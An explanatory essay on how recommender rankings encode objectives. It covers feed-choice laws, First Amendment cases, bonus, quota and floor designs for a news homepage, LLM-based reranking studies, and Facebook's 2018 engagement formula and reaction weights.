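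Two days later Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. In *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) replies that the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform, and that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

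That is a good reply about engagement, but it doesn't address satisfaction. Mosseri's claim about satisfaction has some support, since several platforms have found that users kept on mostly chronological feeds come back less often. But Twitter users rated their ranked tweets only slightly higher than their chronological ones, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp drop in satisfaction.

His figure is also an upper limit, and it doesn't measure the law's effect on Instagram as a whole. If a tenth of users, with average habits, switched to a chronological feed and their engagement halved, total engagement would fall by 5%. People who choose a chronological feed may well like it better than people assigned to one in a company's test.

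Europeans already have a similar right. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make that option easier to reach and to stop returning users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

*Duty of choice* (First Principles Policy, 2026) criticises the Australian plan for offering only two feeds and argues that users should have much more control. The newsletter quotes the columnist Sinclair Davidson, who calls the plan redundant because most platforms already have a "Following" tab and says the minister concedes that most users will stay with the algorithm. A compulsory prompt would still add something, because people have to find the tab for themselves. More choice would help users whose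 feeds serve them badly.

It would do very little for the news site's editor, who objects to what contented readers don't see. Suppose the site offered a chronological page with five council stories and 5% of visitors chose it. They would make 500 visits a day. If they read 2% of the council stories shown to them, they would read 500 × 5 × 0.02 = 50, compared with 400 if everyone's page carried two. The real gain might be smaller, because the people who switched would probably be those who already looked for council news.

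The other 95% would see no change, and neither would the residents who never visit the library, although it matters to them too. Giving polluters' customers the right to buy from a cleaner factory doesn't clean the river unless enough of them switch, and those who live upstream have no particular reason to. Offering more rankings has the same limitation, however good the rankings are.

A chronological feed may not serve the outsiders' aim even for the people who choose it. It shows posts from whatever accounts they follow, and in the X experiment, turning the ranking off did not reverse the political effects of turning it on.

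### The limits of American law

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts what legislators can do about this. The Supreme Court held in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) that Florida could not force newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. A law requiring the news site to carry two council stories would very probably fail for the same reason.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) extended much of this reasoning to social media. Texas and Florida had passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate and rank posts, partly because legislators believed the companies suppressed conservatives. All nine justices sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. In guidance that five justices fully joined, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its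 own standards, and that the state may not change that mix just to get what it considers a better ideological balance.

If a government imposed the editor's demand for political variety on everyone's page, its aim would look a lot like the interest the Court rejected. But the majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", so its guidance did not cover pure engagement ranking. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also suggested that an algorithm that just shows people what it predicts they will like might have weaker protection. An operator that demotes misinformation has a better claim to be an editor than one that says it only counts clicks, which gives operators a legal reason to admit that they have their own aims.

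Treating recommendations as a platform's own expression can expose the platform to liability. In August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations this way. TikTok therefore could not defeat a claim over the death of a ten-year-old who had attempted a "blackout challenge" by invoking the law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. In September 2025 another appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting "addictive feeds" for minors, so courts have not ruled out all regulation of engagement ranking on constitutional grounds.

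The First Amendment restricts only governments, so editors, residents and shareholders can still press the owner for council news, and the owner can agree.

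## Writing the new aim into the objective and checking the result

Suppose the owner of the news site agrees with the editor to put two council stories on every visitor's homepage. The engineers then have to build that into software that has so far counted only clicks. They could give each council story extra points, require a minimum number, reserve slots for council news, or let visitors say what they want. The choice matters because some of these methods can't reliably put two council stories on every homepage.

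### Why a bonus overshoots

The simplest change is to add a bonus, b, to the score of every council story. Celebrity stories still score 0.06, and council stories now score 0.02 + b. If b is below 0.04, celebrity stories keep all ten slots. If b is above 0.04, council stories take all ten, and clicks fall from 0.60 to 0.20 per visit.

At exactly 0.04, all the stories tie. The engineers could break the tie by showing ten council stories on one visit in five, chosen at random, and ten celebrity stories on the rest. That would average two council stories and 0.52 clicks per visit, but four visits in five would include no council news. Rolf and colleagues' proof that a weighted sum can reach every point on a trade-off curve relies on random choices of this kind.

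With a quota, the editor gets what the owner promised. The software fills two slots with council stories and eight with celebrity stories on every visit. This yields the expected 0.52 clicks per visit, 13% fewer than before.

The 0.04 gap between the two click rates still matters because each council slot added to the quota loses that many clicks per visit, and each one removed regains them. Economists call this the shadow price of the requirement. For the owner, it comes to $8 a day per slot. A bonus treats each council story as worth a certain number of extra clicks. Since the loss is the same for all ten slots, a bonus below 0.04 puts council stories in none of them and a bonus above 0.04 puts them in all ten.

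Real stories vary in appeal, which softens the jump. Take the five council stories that visitors click 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of the time. Each gets a slot once its click rate plus the bonus exceeds 0.06:

| Bonus | Identical council stories (2%): number shown | Clicks per visit | Varied council stories: number shown | Clicks per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.59 |
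| 0.025 | 0 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.035 | 0 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 0.045 | 10 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |

With varied stories, a bonus of 0.025 gives the editor exactly two council stories, but only on that day. If a scandal pushes the celebrity stories up to 7%, the same bonus results in one council story. In a slow week, when the celebrity stories get 5%, it results in three.

The engineers can also soften the jump by shrinking the bonus with each additional council story. A constant bonus treats the tenth story as worth as much as the first, which the editor doesn't believe. Suppose the first is worth 0.10 clicks to the site, the second 0.05 and the third 0.025. If showing each council story loses the site the same 0.04 clicks, the software adds the first two, because each is worth more than that loss, and then stops. The page would still have two council stories if the loss rose to 0.045 or fell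 to 0.03. X similarly marks down each additional post from the same author.

With a bonus, the site decides how much engagement it will give up for a council story, and the number of stories shown varies. If it sets a quota instead, the number is fixed but the lost engagement varies. Governments make the same choice between taxing pollution and capping it. A bonus suits an operator that has many varied items, knows roughly what the new aim is worth, and can accept results that vary from day to day. Aftenposten's blend of popularity and personal interest is a weighted score of this sort. A quota is more suitable when the operator has made a promise that must hold on every page.

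### Floors, reserved slots and re-ranking

A floor sets only a minimum. If three council stories each got 7% on the day of the library vote, ranking by clicks would put all three on the page. A floor of two would keep all three, while a rule of exactly two would remove a story that visitors wanted. The editor is worried about too little council news, so a floor fits the complaint better than an exact number.

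Floors can also protect suppliers. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, a survey by Jannach (2022), gives the example of a job site that must show each paid advert a minimum number of times. A hotel-booking platform may also have to give every property some exposure, because owners who get no bookings may stop listing their rooms.

A floor is only as good as the measure it uses. If the news site required its pages to have a divergence of at most 0.02 from the editor's target mix, one council story would be enough, because it brings the divergence down to 0.014.

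Reserved slots fix the position of council stories as well as their number. Visitors to the invented site click equally in every slot, but on most real pages few people look at the bottom, so a site could satisfy a floor by putting two council stories there. Reserving the second slot prevents this. It also lets an editor choose the story, so council stories don't have to compete with one another for clicks. But somebody has to fill the slot even on days when the council has done nothing of interest. The site could release the slot when no story reaches a grade the editor has set.

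Operators can apply any of these rules by re-ranking, which means reordering the list after the main model has scored it. Jannach says this is probably the most common way to balance competing aims. Re-ranking doesn't change the model, and operators can switch it off quickly if something goes wrong. They can also train the model on several aims at once, but then they have to retrain it whenever they change their minds about those aims.

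Re-ranking can't bring back a story that an earlier step removed. If the first rough filter passes on only the 50 stories with the most past clicks, and none is about the council, no rule for the final page can add one. On a large platform, the new aim therefore has to affect the choice of candidates too.

### Giving a language model the objective in words

All these rules depend on what counts as council news, and a simple category label doesn't distinguish an investigation from a car-park notice. A language model can read both and follow a written instruction, such as "prefer stories that help residents judge a council decision".

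*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested written objectives on YouTube recommendations. The researchers took the viewing records of 128 US adults and had automated accounts replay the videos in order, recording the top 30 recommendations beside each one. Selecting for political content left 9,848 overlapping sessions from 97 people. Each session had ten watched videos and a list of candidates.

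Three language models then reordered the candidates using short summaries. One instruction told them only to match the person's recent viewing. The other also told them to include a broader range of topics and political views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political content.

The table shows how likely a conspiratorial or extreme video was to rank above a randomly chosen other video. A figure of 0.5 means each was equally likely to rank higher. The results are for people who had been watching right-leaning videos, because the data contained fewer left-leaning sessions and little conspiratorial or extreme content from the left.

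| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Match recent viewing | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match, broaden and demote | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The instruction to demote such videos clearly worked, while the one to broaden political views had much less effect. It undid some of the narrowing that came from matching people's past viewing, but the top ten recommendations were not detectably more politically varied than YouTube's own.

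Ghasemian and colleagues report that the extra instructions made the rankings somewhat less relevant than pure matching did, but no less relevant than YouTube's. The comparison with YouTube favours the new rankings, because YouTube aims at something other than what the main relevance test measured. That test was whether a ranking put the video most similar to the one the person watched next near the top, and YouTube's order did no better than chance. Nobody saw the reordered lists, so the study couldn't measure how much viewing YouTube would lose by using them.

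The labels contain errors too. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to decide which videos were conspiratorial or extreme, and compared its answers with human judgements of 300 videos. It found 88% of the videos that people had labelled this way, but people agreed with only 62% of its flags. If 100 videos in 1,000 were extreme, a model with those rates would catch 88 and wrongly flag about 54 others. If only 10 in 1,000 were extreme and the model wrongly flagged other videos at the same rate as before, it would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 59. A site that used those labels to demote videos would mostly demote ones that weren't extreme.

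The two main annotators also disagreed with each other about the labels, with an agreement score of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be cases where reasonable people differ. These figures describe the labels used to score the experiment, and each model could make mistakes more or less often when reordering.

The same written instruction had a much weaker effect on GPT-4o-mini than on the other two models. Unlike the others, GPT-5.6 Sol did not promote extreme videos even without the extra instructions. In another test, it refused 590 of 600 requests to prioritise partisan content. An operator that changes its language model may therefore change its system's objective even if the written instructions stay the same, so it needs to repeat its tests after each change.

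A language model could also rank posts by values that each user chooses, such as tolerance or tradition. The system would need to know each user's values, which may differ between settings. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied this variation in chat logs, using a tool meant for self-reflection rather than for ranking feeds. Eighteen people supplied 79 logs, and a language model rated how strongly each person expressed ten values with each friend, relative or colleague.

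A classifier using the values alone matched a conversation to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing. For someone with four relationships, that would mean being right about 40% of the time instead of 25%. The differences it found also agreed with what participants had said beforehand about their relationships. The signal is real but far too weak for confident judgements about one person. It also suggests that a ranking based on how someone talks to colleagues might not suit what they want to read at home. Asking people directly which values they want in a feed avoids the guesswork, but they may still need more than one setting.

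### Letting users give the instructions

On 13 October 2026 Facebook introduced controls that let people describe what they want in their own words. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add topics, remove ones Facebook thinks interest them, or type a request into a chatbot. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. The company says recommendations then "update in real time".

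Meta had already tried the feature on Instagram. It reached Reels in December 2025 and the main feed and Explore page in June 2026, according to Сизов (2026) in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*.

Offering both buttons and free text seems sensible. Jannach cites a study of chatbot recommenders in which combining the two worked best, but warns that controls take effort to use. Their value depends on how much weight a request gets relative to later behaviour. Someone who asks for less celebrity gossip and then clicks on it will soon see it again if each click counts as fresh evidence of interest. Meta could test whether requests last by tracking how much of the unwanted topic people see a day, a week and three months after making one. The later measurements matter because the European Commission's preliminary finding is that TikTok's "not interested" button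 stops helping after a while.

These controls, like a right to switch the ranking off, would do little for the news editor, because contented readers have no reason to use them. But the site could combine them with a floor by showing everyone two council stories at first and letting people remove them. If only one visitor in twenty did so, the residents would keep most of the benefit and nobody would have council news forced on them.

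### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook rewrote its objective. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to reconstruct what followed.

That January Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for the company's product managers. Their job had been to show users relevant posts, and now it was to get friends and relatives talking to each other more. Zuckerberg cited research showing that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The documents show that the company was also motivated by a fear that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years.

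The new measure gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Four significant comments were therefore worth more than 100 likes, whether the comments were congratulations or insults.

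By Facebook's own figures, the change did much of what the company wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as predicted, but that comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. One memo reported that people found posts from close friends more meaningful and more trustworthy. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

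Publishers lost readers in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local-news site Topix. Some publishers adapted. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed list of things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it.

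Political parties also adapted to the change. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of it. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

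The new measure was a poor proxy for the meaningful conversations Facebook wanted people to have. It counted comments, which arguments produce in large numbers. Predicting more accurately who would comment would have made the problem worse.

Facebook also judged a proposed repair to the measure by its effect on that same measure. One part of the measure boosted posts that the software predicted people would share or discuss further along a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this boost for civic and health information, after early tests showed that reducing it limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the measure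 itself. If a measure counts angry arguments as successes, a repair that reduces them will count as a loss.

### The "angry" button

The best-documented repair concerns the weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook began counting each reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. Publicly, the company said reactions counted "a little more than likes". Staff soon warned that the weighting could favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

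In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. A later proposal to lower the angry face's weight further fell through because senior staff were wary of treating emotions differently. In 2020 Facebook cut every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not change, according to an internal document. Facebook could have made this improvement earlier without losing engagement.

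The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often, so it promoted far more posts. The figures support this. In one week people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for a reaction, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the points from those three.

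But a small share of the total can decide which posts come first. If two posts each have 1,000 likes and one also has 500 angry reactions, that post scores 3,500 and the other scores 1,000. Both accounts can be right, and Cato's figures may help explain why removing the weight didn't reduce activity.

Other weights also caused trouble. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. Facebook gave live video, which it wanted people to try, up to 600 times the usual weight, then capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

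Some of Facebook's penalties didn't work either. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores, but a post that had scored a billion still had half a billion and stayed at the top of the feed. Anyone who adds a penalty to a ranking should check it on the highest-scoring posts as well as on typical ones.

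### How much of the anger came from the formula?

The documents are strong evidence that producers responded to the 2018 formula, but weaker evidence of how much it changed politics. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, and parties that go negative have a reason to blame the algorithm. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43%, but it measured the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier anyway. Donald Trump's former digital strategist told Hagey and Horwitz that political videos began to lose reach in mid-2017, before the change.

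Nieman Lab described a 2019 analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab added that such articles might have risen regardless of the ranking. Warzel points out in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us* that the feed before 2018 had also rewarded plenty of poor material, which kept people scrolling passively and left them feeling worse. Facebook's new objective should therefore be compared with the flawed one it replaced.

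A later Facebook change allows a more careful test of whether publishers respond to ranking. On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content, partly by giving less weight to comments and shares. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared the online and print headlines of the same articles in major US newspapers. Facebook does not affect who sees a printed page, so the print headline shows roughly how editors would present the story without Facebook's influence.

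Shen scored each headline's slant by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used its phrases. Online headlines were generally more slanted than print ones. In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap between the print and online versions was about 0.71 units wider for each extra unit of slant in the print headline. In the three weeks after, that figure was about 0.41, a 43% reduction. Over four weeks on each side, the reduction was 31%.

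Views per post fell by about a quarter, while engagement per view stayed the same, so readers' tastes probably hadn't changed. The newspapers also posted as often as before. Shen repeated the test on dates when Facebook had announced nothing and found no such effect. The evidence that editors were responding to Facebook is good, but it comes from a few weeks around a single date.

The measure of slant is also crude. One online headline in *The New York Times* read "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and scored as strongly left-leaning. The print version, about "Dismantling the Care Act", scored as neutral, although few readers would find it less critical of Republicans. Shen's result shows that newspapers changed their political vocabulary, but their headlines may not have become fairer.

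Shen also estimates that Facebook roughly tripled the reward for slant compared with readers' own preferences, and that changing the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant added online. These figures come from a model of how readers, Facebook and newspapers behave, so they depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the before-and-after comparison.

The emotional tone of the headlines didn't change after July 2022, which fits poorly with the Polish party's account of becoming more negative to suit the ranking. But the 2022 change targeted political content, and newspaper editors may be slower than campaign staff to change their tone. The headline study doesn't prove that ranking makes the news angrier.

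### Why experiments on readers miss this

Clementson argued in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (November 2026) that research on feeds concentrates too much on whether they persuade their readers. People who post also learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. That change could be a serious problem even if an experiment finds that changing someone's feed doesn't change their mind.

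AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes one such experiment, published that July. Researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, political polarisation or trust in the media, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation.

That is good evidence against large, quick effects on individual readers. It doesn't test Clementson's argument, because it changed too few people's feeds to affect what publishers produce. But his article is a commentary, so evidence for his argument has to come from work like Shen's and from Facebook's own documents. These show that producers respond to ranking, but not how much this harms readers or politics.

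If producers respond to what a platform rewards, an operator can improve what they produce by changing the rewards. In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue that people on social media quickly learn to post whatever earns likes, accurate or not. They propose rewarding users for accuracy as well, and say their research shows that this can reduce misinformation while keeping people engaged.

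### Checking the news site's new page

The owner and editor of the news site should expect their two council slots to change what reporters write. Two council stories a day are enough to fill the slots, so the owner could cut the council desk from ten stories to two without changing the homepage, and the quota would still look like a complete success. A bonus would instead tempt reporters to pass off celebrity stories as council news ("Mayor dances at pop star's wedding"). If clicks decide which council stories fill the slots, reporters will learn that a story about a shouting match between councillors does better than one about the budget.

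To check the effect on readers, the site can keep a random 5% of visitors on the old page for a year, long enough for cancellations and missed visits to show up. It must also record every other change to the ranking during that time. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises an earlier Facebook experiment for failing to account for emergency changes the company made to its ranking after the 2020 US election. If the ordinary feed changes halfway through a test, the comparison no longer measures that feed's usual effect.

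Both groups of visitors see pages made from the same reporters' stories, so comparing the groups can't reveal a change in those stories. To detect one, the site has to track the newsroom's output, starting before the launch: how many council stories reporters file, how many involve original reporting, and what the headlines are like. A group of regional sites could introduce the quota at half its sites and compare the two halves. Platforms could do the same by country or topic, and could ask publishers what they have changed, as Facebook's researchers did with political parties.

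Some measures should stay out of the objective. Facebook's surveys showed dissatisfaction in the summer of 2018 while its chosen measure looked good. The surveys could reveal this because the formula wasn't designed to raise their scores. The news site could likewise check its results with its editors' blind grades for random pages and a survey of what residents know about the council's work. The survey should include people who never visit the site, since the quota is partly for their benefit. If the site asked 400 residents before the launch and another 400 a year later whether they knew about the library consultation, a change of less than about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

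Before launch, the owner and editor should also set a review date, perhaps six months later, and agree on what would make them change the rule. They might raise the minimum grade for a council story if the random pages get poor marks, or reconsider the quota if cancellations rise. Click rates will have moved by then, so the clicks given up for each slot may no longer be 0.04. On a large platform the ranking will have changed too, since Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes its models and their inputs as changing frequently. Facebook's staff were warning about the reaction weights as early as 2017, but the angry face kept some weight until September 2020. At the news site, the panel of residents could do the review, since they don't lose money if the council stories stay.
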